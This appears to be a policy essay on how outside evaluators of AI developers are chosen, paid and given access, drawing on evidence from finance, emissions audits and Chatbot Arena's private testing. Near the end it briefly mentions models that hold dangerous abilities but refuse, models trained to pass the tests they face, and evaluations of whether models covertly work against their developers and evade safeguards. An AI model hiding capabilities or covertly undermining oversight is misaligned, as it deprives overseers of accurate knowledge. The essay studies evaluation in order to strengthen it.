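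Frenkel and colleagues proved that, in their model, more outside coverage always brings prices closer to firms' true values on average. This is true even when coverage crowds out disclosure, because the firms that stop disclosing are those that investors were already valuing about correctly. Estimates of individual firms can still get worse. In the example, a developer whose risk of 9 is missed by the outsider is now estimated at 5.5 instead of 5.9.

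The result also depends on the outsider publishing everything it finds and having information as good as the manager's. If the outsider's information is less precise, as it often would be for an AI evaluator without access to internal logs, crowding in and crowding out can happen together. An outside report is a sign that the manager probably knows something too, so silence becomes riskier after a report and safer when there is none. Frenkel and colleagues needed extra assumptions to show that total information still rises in this case.

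#### The cost of being caught

In the basic model, a manager loses nothing by staying silent about something that the outsider then reveals. In an extension, investors punish a firm when an outsider publishes news that the firm withheld, and they punish it more when they are more confident that the firm knew. This threat makes firms disclose more.

Even a modest penalty for being caught can outweigh crowding out. When the outsider exposes half of the developers with proof, a penalty equivalent to one extra point of assessed risk raises the cutoff from 5.5 to about 6.5, which is higher than it was with no outsider.

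Frenkel and colleagues found that no penalty, however large, can produce full disclosure. If nearly every informed firm disclosed, investors would assume that a silent firm hadn't known, and the few firms hiding something would escape punishment. Ignorance works as an excuse only if outsiders sometimes find things that firms don't know. A leaked internal test report rules out that excuse because it proves that the developer had the result.

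For AI, the balance probably differs by type of information. Frenkel and colleagues expect crowding out for information that an analyst is very unlikely to learn before the firm does, such as clinical-trial results. The results of a developer's internal safety tests are similar. Outside testers could be the first to find a new way around a released model's safeguards, so their work on safeguards is more likely to draw out disclosure. Crowding out affects only what a developer can choose to disclose. California requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whatever outsiders publish, but they can still decide how much detail to include.

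### Firms that lost their analysts

Analysts choose which firms to follow, so comparing firms that have many analysts with firms that have few would be a poor test of crowding out. Balakrishnan, Billings and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Shaping Liquidity*, a working paper that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2014, by studying firms that lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Between 2000 and 2008, 43 US brokers closed their research departments because the business had become less profitable, and thousands of firms lost an analyst as a result.

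The working paper examines 2,095 cases in which a firm lost analyst coverage during a quarter, across 1,468 firms that had previously issued earnings forecasts. It matches each case with a firm that had not lost an analyst and was similar in size, volatility, analyst coverage and ease of trading. Before the closures, 27.5 percent of the affected firms issued a forecast in a given quarter. Losing an analyst raised that likelihood by 4.9 percentage points relative to the matched firms, a 17.8 percent increase from the starting level, and most of the increase lasted for a year.

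Much of the information firms added was bad news. They became 15.8 percent more likely to issue a forecast below what analysts expected, but no more likely to issue a favourable one. This suggests that the analysts had been supplying the news firms least wanted to announce.

The response also depended on whom the firm had lost.

| Analyst lost | Rise in the likelihood of a forecast (percentage points) |
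|---|---|
| More than 50 miles from the firm's headquarters | 3.1 |
| Within 50 miles | 9.0 |
| Served only institutional investors | 1.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Served retail investors | 6.1 |
| Not highly rated | 3.1 |
| Highly rated | 13.3 |

Firms responded about twice as strongly to losing an analyst whose work concerned the firm itself as to losing one whose work concerned its industry. That fits the theory, since managers are more likely to know already what the first kind of analyst finds. Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked at firms that lost a market maker, a dealer that stands ready to buy and sell their shares. Those shares also became harder to trade, but the firms did not issue more forecasts. This suggests that firms that lost an analyst were replacing the lost information, not responding to their shares becoming harder to trade.

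Firms replaced only part of what they lost when an analyst stopped covering them. Shares of firms with a history of forecasting became harder to trade, but this liquidity partly recovered in the next quarter. Firms that had never forecast had a larger drop in liquidity, which did not recover. Only 27 of 769 such firms, or 3.5 percent, began forecasting in the quarter after they lost an analyst. Firms that habitually met or beat analysts' expectations, which can be a sign of managed earnings, also responded less. A regulator that lost an outside evaluator therefore shouldn't count on the developers that disclose least to provide the missing information.

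This is good evidence of modest crowding out, at least for earnings forecasts. Of every 100 firms that lost an analyst, about five issued a forecast that they otherwise would not have. But the closures removed an outside source, and adding one may not reduce firms' own reporting by the same amount. For example, a developer that has published detailed system cards for several models might find it awkward to stop when a new evaluator appears.

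### Firms exposed to short sellers

Analysts often want good relations with the firms they cover, but short sellers don't need such relations. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less, so they profit from bad news and have a reason to look for it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran an experiment that should have made short selling easier. It ranked the stocks in the Russell 3000 index by trading volume, picked every third one, and exempted these "pilot" stocks from May 2005 to August 2007 from rules that restricted short sales when prices were falling. Because the choice was effectively random, later differences between pilot firms and the rest should reflect the exemption.

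Fang, Huang and Karpoff (2016), in *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, examined discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement rather than on cash received or paid. Managers can use them to make a bad quarter look better. During the experiment, pilot firms' discretionary accruals fell, and the firms became less likely to just beat an earnings target. Both measures returned to earlier levels when the experiment ended. Pilot firms were also more likely to be caught for frauds that had begun before the experiment. On this evidence, pressure from outsiders with opposing interests made firms' accounts more accurate.

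Li and Zhang (2015), in *Short Selling Pressure, Stock Price Behavior, and Management Forecast Precision*, found that managers of pilot firms in the same experiment made their bad-news forecasts less precise. Share prices react less to a vague forecast, so a manager who fears a sharp fall can give a wide range instead of a single figure, which is still true but gives investors less information.

The two findings are compatible. Managers under pressure may switch from misreporting that outsiders can catch to vague statements that outsiders can't prove wrong. An AI developer might report benchmark scores more carefully once others can re-run them, while replacing its estimate of how often a safeguard fails with a statement that failures are "rare". A study that counted only false claims would record an improvement. Grossman's sceptical buyer would read "rare" as the highest failure rate the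 word allows, so vagueness helps the developer only when readers are less sceptical.

However, neither finding is secure. In *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, Black, Desai and colleagues (2020) looked for ways the pilot could have influenced managers and found no evidence that it increased short interest (the number of shares sold short at a given time), lowered returns or frightened managers. They then re-examined four studies that reported indirect effects, using a sample close to the actual experiment, and found minimal support for those effects. Fang, Huang and Karpoff wrote a reply, which the published version of the reanalysis cites, so their result is at least disputed.

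Researchers disagree partly about whether the pilot put firms under pressure. Li and Zhang cite evidence that short-selling activity rose, while Black and colleagues point to unchanged short interest. Both can be true if traders sold short more often but closed their positions sooner, though it is less clear why that would worry a manager.

The number of studies is also a reason for doubt. In *The Road to False Positives*, Desai, Litvak and colleagues (2024) count more than 80 studies that report indirect effects of this one experiment, and argue that many are probably false positives. If researchers tested 1,000 outcomes that the pilot had not affected, about 50 would pass the usual 5 percent test by luck, and choosing among samples and statistical methods would produce more false positives. The analyst closures are therefore stronger evidence of how firms react to outsiders. The short-selling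 studies mainly suggest looking for vagueness as well as error.

### Developers' and outsiders' reports on AI

The closest evidence from AI concerns social impacts, not catastrophic risks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when they released models with 248 later sources, mostly academic papers and public leaderboards. It scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

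Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap held for all seven topics in a statistical model that accounted for differences between developers, countries and years.

Some of this gap probably comes from how the sources entered the sample. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias was almost certain to score well on bias. A developer's release report entered the sample whether or not it discussed bias, and scored 0 if it didn't. Of the 248 later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from developers, and 20 were developers' comparisons of their own models with others'. The scores also measure detail rather than soundness, so a detailed but badly designed evaluation could still get a 3.

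#### Why the decline does not show crowding out

Developers' reporting became less detailed over time, especially on environmental impact and bias. Meta, for example, reported bias evaluations in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Even if third-party evaluation grew over the same years, that would not by itself show that it caused developers to report less.

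The two trends could easily have other explanations. As models became commercially important, they may have attracted more outside researchers while giving developers more to lose by publishing unflattering results. Academics may also have studied bias because developers had stopped reporting it, rather than the reverse. The mix of developers changed too, and each quarter covers few models. Developers' average score for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third.

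Comparing topics gives a rough test of whether outside information replaces developers' own reporting. If it does, developers' reporting should fall most on the topics where outsiders supply the most information. Outsiders study bias and sensitive content thoroughly but can't measure environmental costs well without developers' figures on computing and energy. Yet between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, developers' average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 to 0.18, while their score for sensitive content fell only from 1.5 to 1.36. Developers and outsiders also both covered sensitive content more consistently than any other topic. Few developers reported on the working conditions of labellers and moderators, and outsiders hardly covered the topic either.

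In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers, some of whom gave other reasons for the decline. One said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because it has become "a touchy subject". Another said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Ten interviews can't show that crowding out played no part, but together with the pattern across topics they make it unlikely to be the main cause.

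These findings may not carry over to dangerous capabilities. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because those concern subjects like biosecurity. A developer that works with an evaluator before release often learns the results first and may include them in its own system card. Counting the evaluator and the developer as separate sources would miss that the evaluator's work added to the developer's report.

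#### What a direct test would need

The broker closures suggest a better design. Suppose an evaluator that has tested several developers' models for cyber risks loses its funding, for reasons unrelated to the developers, and stops testing. Researchers could compare how the amount of detail in the developers' next system cards changes on cyber risks and on topics the evaluator never covered. If the average detail score rose from 1.0 to 1.6 on cyber risks and from 1.0 to 1.2 on the other topics, the estimated crowding-out effect would be 0.4 points. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators, might supply some of the data.

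Such a study would have far fewer cases than the 1,468 firms that lost analysts, since there are only a few frontier developers. Researchers would also have to separate what each developer wrote in its system card from what the evaluator contributed. Otherwise, losing the evaluator's results could make the card shorter and hide any extra information the developer had volunteered to replace them.

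## When developers choose and pay their evaluators

Anyone who wants to test an unreleased AI model needs the developer's permission and often its money, whereas stock analysts and short sellers can study a company without its permission. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that many assessor organisations are small and could easily come to depend on the companies whose models they assess. Several US proposals would have governments license private assessors, but AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically still choose and pay the assessors.

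Competition for clients may make evaluators lenient, but a developer can also get a misleading report when every evaluator is honest.

### Picking among honest results

Suppose a model's true risk is 55 on a 100-point scale. Each evaluator's score is right on average, but scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds fall between 45 and 65. The developer commissions several evaluators, reads all their reports and publishes only the lowest score.

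With two evaluators, the published score is on average 5.6 points too low (the standard deviation divided by √π). With three it is 8.5 points too low, and with five it is 11.6. The evaluators are unbiased, so the error comes entirely from the developer's choice of which score to publish.

If the regulator requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more, this model should get them. The table shows how often it would go without them.

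| Evaluators | Average understatement if the developer publishes the lowest score | Chance that the lowest score is below 50 | Chance that the average of all scores is below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 5.6 | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 8.5 | 67% | 19% |
| 5 | 11.6 | 84% | 13% |

If the developer must file every result it commissioned, the regulator can remove the understatement by averaging them. Extra evaluators then improve the regulator's estimate instead of worsening it. The calculation assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent. If they share methods, their scores differ less, so the developer gains less by choosing among them, but averaging also removes less of the error.

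A sceptical regulator could try to correct for shopping without such a rule. If it knows that the developer used three evaluators, it can add 8.5 points to the published score. If it only suspects shopping, it will also add 8.5 points to the score of a developer that used one evaluator and published the result, and that developer would then do better to start shopping too.

A filing rule therefore works only if the regulator can find out which tests took place. A developer might ask for an informal preview, or cancel a test that is going badly before there is a report to file. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes similar behavior in US health insurance, where some health plans that voluntarily reported their quality to a national committee told it not to publish their results under their names.

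A filing rule also doesn't stop a developer from picking a lenient evaluator at the start. Suppose the 10-point spread comes from lasting differences in method, so that everyone in the industry knows which of five evaluators tends to give the lowest scores. The developer can hire only that evaluator and file its single report. The score is still 11.6 points too low on average, even though the developer has hidden nothing. To prevent this, someone other than the developer has to choose the evaluator.

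### Why economic models disagree about competition

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, explained how credit ratings can be inflated even when agencies are honest. A company that sells bonds pays an agency to rate how likely the bonds are to default. In their model, each agency reports its honest estimate, but the seller sees several ratings and publishes only the most favourable. The seller has little reason to shop for ratings when an asset is simple, because agencies largely agree, and more reason when it is complex, because their estimates differ more. Adding agencies makes the bias worse, because the seller has more ratings to choose from.

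In the risk example, the understatement grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the scores. With three evaluators, it is 1.7 points if the standard deviation is 2 and 16.9 points if the standard deviation is 20. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the standard deviation is probably closer to the larger figure, because results depend heavily on how skilfully the evaluator prompts the model.

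#### Readers who trust the report

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models credit rating agencies that can lie. An agency sets its fee, studies an investment and proposes a rating. The seller then decides whether to buy the rating, and the agency earns the fee only if the seller does. No seller pays to publish a bad rating, so an agency that finds a bad investment must either lie or lose the fee. If it lies and the investment defaults, investors ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore lies whenever the fee is larger than the future profit it expects to lose by lying.

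Sophisticated investors in the model see through these incentives, but trusting investors take a published rating at face value and, when there is no rating, don't suspect that the seller is hiding a bad one. The more trusting investors there are, the more a good rating is worth to the seller, and the more the agency can charge for it. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more rating inflation in booms, when investors check less and fewer defaults expose inflated ratings.

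They also find that two honest agencies produce a worse outcome than one. Suppose each evaluator correctly classifies a model as safe or dangerous 80 percent of the time. With one evaluator, a dangerous model gets a favourable report 20 percent of the time. With two, it gets at least one favourable report 36 percent of the time (1 − 0.8²), and the developer can withhold any unfavourable one. A trusting official would then accept more dangerous models, even though two evaluators together know more than one.

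Two agencies can still be better than one if competition makes them honest. The second rating adds little information to the first, so neither agency can charge much, and a small fee may not be worth lying for. This happens only when few investors are trusting. When Bolton and colleagues calculated the cost of a lost reputation within a two-period model, instead of assuming it, a single agency was always more efficient.

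The best arrangement in the analysis has two agencies and requires the seller to buy a rating from each. The agencies have no reason to lie because their fees no longer depend on the ratings they give, and the seller cannot hide either rating. For AI, this suggests a law that requires several evaluations and gives the developer no say over which ones the regulator sees.

Paying evaluators upfront can weaken their reason to do careful work. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main credit rating agencies that sellers would pay for the initial analysis whatever the rating. Bolton and colleagues conclude that this removes the reason to inflate a rating but still lets the seller hide one, so regulators should also make agencies disclose every rating. They add that an agency that has already been paid may do as little work as possible, so someone also has to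 check its methods. An AI evaluator paid upfront could similarly run a few easy tests and truthfully report that it found nothing.

#### Certifiers who commit to a rule

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, reached a more hopeful result. In Lizzeri's model, certifiers discover a seller's private information and choose how much to reveal to buyers. A single certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, but competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

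In a simplified version using the 0-to-10 risk scale from the earlier sections, suppose the only certifier gives the same certificate to any model that meets a very low standard. A sceptical regulator assumes an uncertified model has a risk of 10 and a certified one has the average risk, 5. Nearly every developer, including the riskiest, will pay well for the certificate, so the certifier has no reason to reveal more.

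If a rival certifier offers to publish exact scores, a developer whose model has a risk of 1 will switch to it, because the regulator will then treat the model as a 1 instead of a 5. The next safest developers then follow, in the same unravelling as before. The certifiers compete for clients throughout, but the clients they win by disclosing more are those with good results.

These results depend on different assumptions about evaluators, their clients and the people who read the reports.

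| | Skreta and Veldkamp | Bolton and colleagues | Lizzeri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the evaluator misreport? | No | Yes, at the risk of losing future business | No, it commits to a disclosure rule |
| Can the client hide a result it dislikes? | Yes | Yes | No, the certifier's rule decides what comes out |
| Who reads the reports? | People who don't allow for shopping | A mix of trusting and sophisticated investors | People who draw the right conclusion from a missing certificate |
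| What do more evaluators do? | Increase the bias | Usually make the market less efficient | Can bring full disclosure |

The commitment matters most for AI. If an evaluator announces its tests and publication rule in advance and the developer can't suppress the result, the market is closer to Lizzeri's. If they decide what to publish after seeing the findings, it is closer to the bond market. It also matters who reads the reports. A technically skilled official may notice that a developer has no report on biological weapons when its rivals do, but a customer who sees the words "independently tested" may not notice.

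Having the readers pay for evaluations would not necessarily help. In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz argue that certification leads to more transparency when sellers pay for it, because buyers can also learn something from a missing certificate. A certifier that sells inspections to buyers benefits when the market stays opaque, because buyers then need more inspections. But this argument, like Lizzeri's, assumes that readers know how to interpret a missing certificate.

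### Evidence from bond ratings and exhaust tests

Rating shopping was common before the 2008 financial crisis. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, as saying, "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on." He added that the market doesn't know which agencies saw a deal but weren't hired to rate it. Bolton and colleagues' model predicts that agencies rate important clients more generously. They cite a study by He, Qian and Strahan that found agencies rated large issuers of structured products more favourably. In one sample of subprime mortgage securities, 12 firms arranged 80 percent of the deals. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so losing one as a client could cost an evaluator much of its income.

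The effect of an extra competitor on the quality of ratings is harder to establish. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated US corporate bond ratings, until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries where Fitch gained more ground with those where it gained less. Where Fitch's market share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded and predicted defaults less accurately. Higher ratings alone could have meant that companies had become safer, but the weaker link with defaults suggests that the ratings had become less accurate.

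However, Fitch may have gained most in industries that were changing in ways that also affected ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence from bond ratings that competition causes harm is therefore disputed.

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested and lets them choose a private testing station. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which gives them a clear motive to be lenient. The study was observational, so it can't rule out every other difference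 between areas with many stations and areas with few, but the lost customers make competition a likely cause.

AI safety testing resembles the exhaust test more than the bond rating in who is harmed by a wrong result. An investor who relies on a bad rating loses money and has a reason to stop trusting the agency. A driver with a faulty car wants it to pass, and other people breathe the fumes. A developer that needs a favourable report to release a model is in much the same position as the driver, since strangers would bear most of the harm from a serious failure.

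Careless certification can attract untrustworthy clients. Dranove and Jin describe a study by Edelman of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites as trustworthy without much checking. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, so an official who took the seal as a good sign would have done worse than one who ignored it.

### How Gujarat changed its pollution audits

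The strongest evidence on how to fix the problem comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required many industrial plants to submit yearly pollution audits and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

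Under the old system, every plant had an outside auditor, and auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. A regulator relying on the audits would have missed most of the violations.

The new system changed the auditors' incentives in four ways. Each change deals with a different problem, and AI regulators could adopt some without the others.

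- **Random assignment.** The researchers allocated auditors to plants by chance, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one. A regulator could assign AI evaluators by lot from a list of qualified ones.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, so a plant could not reward or punish them for their findings. Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar pool for AI, with a fund that selects the assessors as well as paying them.
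- **Back-checks.** Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, so an auditor who invented a reading ran a real risk of exposure.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, auditors earned more when their readings were closer to the back-checks. This gave them a reason to measure carefully, which a fixed fee does not.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Those who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to the new system attracting more honest people. The plants in the new system responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. This suggests that more accurate reports can change what companies do as well as what officials know.

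The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve by itself, or whether central payment would work without back-checks. Lawmakers who copy only the pool of money should not expect the full 80 percent.

Back-checks would also be harder for AI than for chimney emissions, where an engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney and get a comparable reading. If a second AI evaluator gets a model to complete a dangerous task that the first reported it couldn't do, the first may have lied, or it may have had less time or worse prompts. Paying evaluators for accuracy based on such comparisons could punish honest ones for bad luck, or encourage them all to use the same methods so that their results agree. It would be safer to reward agreement only where tests are easy to repeat, such as a fixed set of questions run on a fixed version of a model.

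### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

The clearest documented case of selective reporting in AI involves a public ranking, not a safety evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, run by the company LMArena, users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests and found that some developers could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score.

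Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain developers knew about the option.

Singh and colleagues then tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A developer that published only the higher score would have moved up the ranking in both cases, even though the two models in the first case were identical.

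The 17-point gap between the copies is well within the scores' margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are ordinary 95 percent margins, each score has a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. Picking the best of 27 equally good versions would then add about 22 points on average. Singh and colleagues also found large gains in their own simulation, but the paper reports the size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another.

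Private testing also gives the developer users' requests, which it can use as training data. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. When the share from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer that repeatedly sends drafts to a paid safety evaluator could likewise learn what the test measures and train the model to pass it. Requiring the developer to file every score would not correct for the effect of that training.

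Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of them seemed to get fewer contests than rivals' models. They disclosed this interest, which gave them a reason to look for unfairness and possibly to overstate it. Their experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on trusting their motives, since LMArena's own voting produced the scores.

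#### The operator's reply

LMArena rejected the study's conclusions. In a statement reported by The Decoder, it called testing before release a legitimate way to find the version users like best, and "a positive thing" if it helps developers meet people's preferences. This is a fair defence of choosing a version that really is better, but it doesn't address the part of a high score that comes from luck.

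LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* acknowledged a selection bias but said that it "vanishes rapidly" because users keep voting on the model with fresh requests. The error does shrink as votes accumulate. Suppose luck puts a version into the ranking 22 points too high after 2,000 votes. After another 8,000 votes, the old votes make up a fifth of the total and the error is down to about 4 points. But readers pay most attention to a score on the day of release, when the error is largest. Counting only the votes cast after the developer has chosen a version would remove the error from the start.

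The operator also said it would state that all developers may test several versions, and mark which models it had retired from the contests. Equal access makes the ranking fairer between companies, since a weaker family of models can no longer beat a stronger one only because its developer knew about private testing. It doesn't make the scores more accurate, because every developer can now publish its luckiest result. Singh and colleagues had wanted LMArena to go further by publishing every score permanently and limiting private versions, for example to three at a time.

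The published score may also belong to a model that the public can't use. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and said it would add the publicly available version. By September 2025, the LMArena Leaderboard Policy (2025) limited the ranking to generally available models, and LMArena had begun to publish a log of changes to its methods.

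Criticism from a rival developer with a commercial grievance seems to have made the operator more open. Singh and colleagues believe that their first questions, in November 2024, partly prompted it to publish a testing policy the following month. The case shows that AI developers select among results when the rules allow it and a good score is valuable. But it concerns users' preferences and public scores, so it can't show how often developers select among the safety results they send to regulators.

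### When reputation keeps a paid evaluator honest

Defenders of paid evaluation argue that an evaluator's main asset is its reputation, because no developer will pay for reports that nobody believes. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. On this view, the risk of a similar collapse should deter evaluators from taking money for dishonest reports.

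The strength of this argument depends on the comparison Bolton and colleagues describe. Suppose an evaluator can earn $2 million by giving a dangerous model a favourable report, but would lose $30 million in future profit if anyone found out. Honesty is more profitable if the chance of exposure is above about 7 percent. At 5 percent, the expected loss is only $1.5 million, so the evaluator gains by lying. Randomly re-checking one report in five would raise the expected loss to at least $6 million, provided the checks reliably caught false reports.

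Inaccurate reports on the most serious AI risks may be unlikely to be exposed. Investors can usually check a bond rating within a few years by seeing whether the bond defaults, but nobody may ever try to use a model that could help with a biological attack for that purpose. Even after an incident, outsiders need to tell a dishonest report from an honest mistake. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work by Benabou and Laroque in which this takes so long that certifiers can build a reputation with accurate reports and exploit it later. They also cite Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, who found that concern for reputation is enough to keep rating agencies honest only when a large share of their income comes from rating simple assets. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator with plenty of routine work that others can check has more to lose from a dishonest report than one that depends on a few contracts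 for tests nobody can repeat.

An evaluator also has to depend on its reputation with regulators and the public, not just with its clients. Dranove and Jin note that a vehicle inspector may gain business from a reputation for easy passes. An AI evaluator's clients likewise have no reason to reject lenient reports, so regulators and the public would have to be able to reject them. Competition can help because a regulator with several qualified evaluators can drop the worst, while a regulator with only one may have to keep using it even after catching it lying. But more competitors also mean that each has less future profit to protect.

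Telling readers who paid for a report protects them less than it seems to. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore argue that when an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, people don't discount the biased advice enough, and the adviser may feel free to exaggerate more.

Many local motor vehicle departments test smog inspectors anonymously instead of waiting for complaints. An AI regulator could similarly plant a dangerous behaviour in a model, give the model to evaluators, and count how many found and reported it. This would give each paid evaluator a record of accuracy before any real disaster, but it would work only if evaluators could not tell the test model from a paying client's.

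## What evaluators are allowed to see and publish

A regulator can remain uninformed even when the evaluator is honest, because the developer usually decides which questions the evaluator may study, which version of the model it gets, how long it has, which records and staff it can consult, and part of what it may publish. Any of these limits can keep a finding from officials, and several mild limits can together block many findings. If there were six limits and each let through 90 percent of the important findings that reached it, only 53 percent would get past all six. Removing one limit would raise that figure only to 59 percent.

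*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments of AI developers up to December 2025 and found that evaluators typically work under one-off, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they would let evaluators work inside the company, and some of the terms of these arrangements became public.

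### How limited access distorts a test

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how much time they have. They define three levels of access, which they believe match the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

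| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Send requests and read the answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training | Also train the model further and see how probable each possible next word was | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings |
| Information | Outline of the training data, statements about the developer's own tests, details of safeguards | Also a detailed description of how the developer ran its tests | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
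| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Models whose release depends on the result |

At Level 1, an evaluator can miss a dangerous capability because it never finds the request that brings it out or can't repeat that request often enough. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts, an evaluator has a 33 percent chance of seeing at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁰) and a 98 percent chance in 200. With Level 2 access, an evaluator can make up for some of the missing attempts by using the probabilities the model assigns to each word to estimate how likely an answer is. It can also train the model further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary requests don't.

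Refusals can also mislead evaluators. A model that doesn't explain how to make a poison may be unable to, or it may have the ability but be trained to refuse. An evaluator can often tell which by reading the model's reasoning or testing a version without safety training. An evaluator with access only to the finished product can't tell, and may report that the model is harmless.

Limited access can also cause false alarms. Suppose the true success rate is 5 percent and the evaluator can make only ten attempts. There is about a 9 percent chance that it sees two or more successes and so reports a rate of at least 20 percent. More attempts would correct this. Missing information can cause false alarms too, such as when an evaluator tests a model with its filters off and doesn't know how well the filters in the released product work.

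The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. They could look for obvious weaknesses with tests they already had, but evaluators with so little time usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed for technical reasons.

The developer may change the model during a longer test, so the results may describe a version that the public never gets. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), that assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. Access to both solves the problem only if the assessors have time to repeat their tests on the final version and they state in their report which version produced each result.

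Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and details of a safety filter could help an attacker get around it. Evaluators who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work, temporary accounts and nondisclosure agreements can manage most of these risks, and that developers can already provide Level 2 access. They assigned access levels using public information, so some evaluators may have had better access than their assigned level indicates.

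A developer cannot fully make up for one restriction on evaluators by being generous elsewhere. Complete records of the training data may not reveal a hidden behaviour that can be found only by inspecting the model's internal workings. The records are also of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read them.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, the voluntary pact that leading AI companies signed in September.

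| | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two public reports, subject to redaction |
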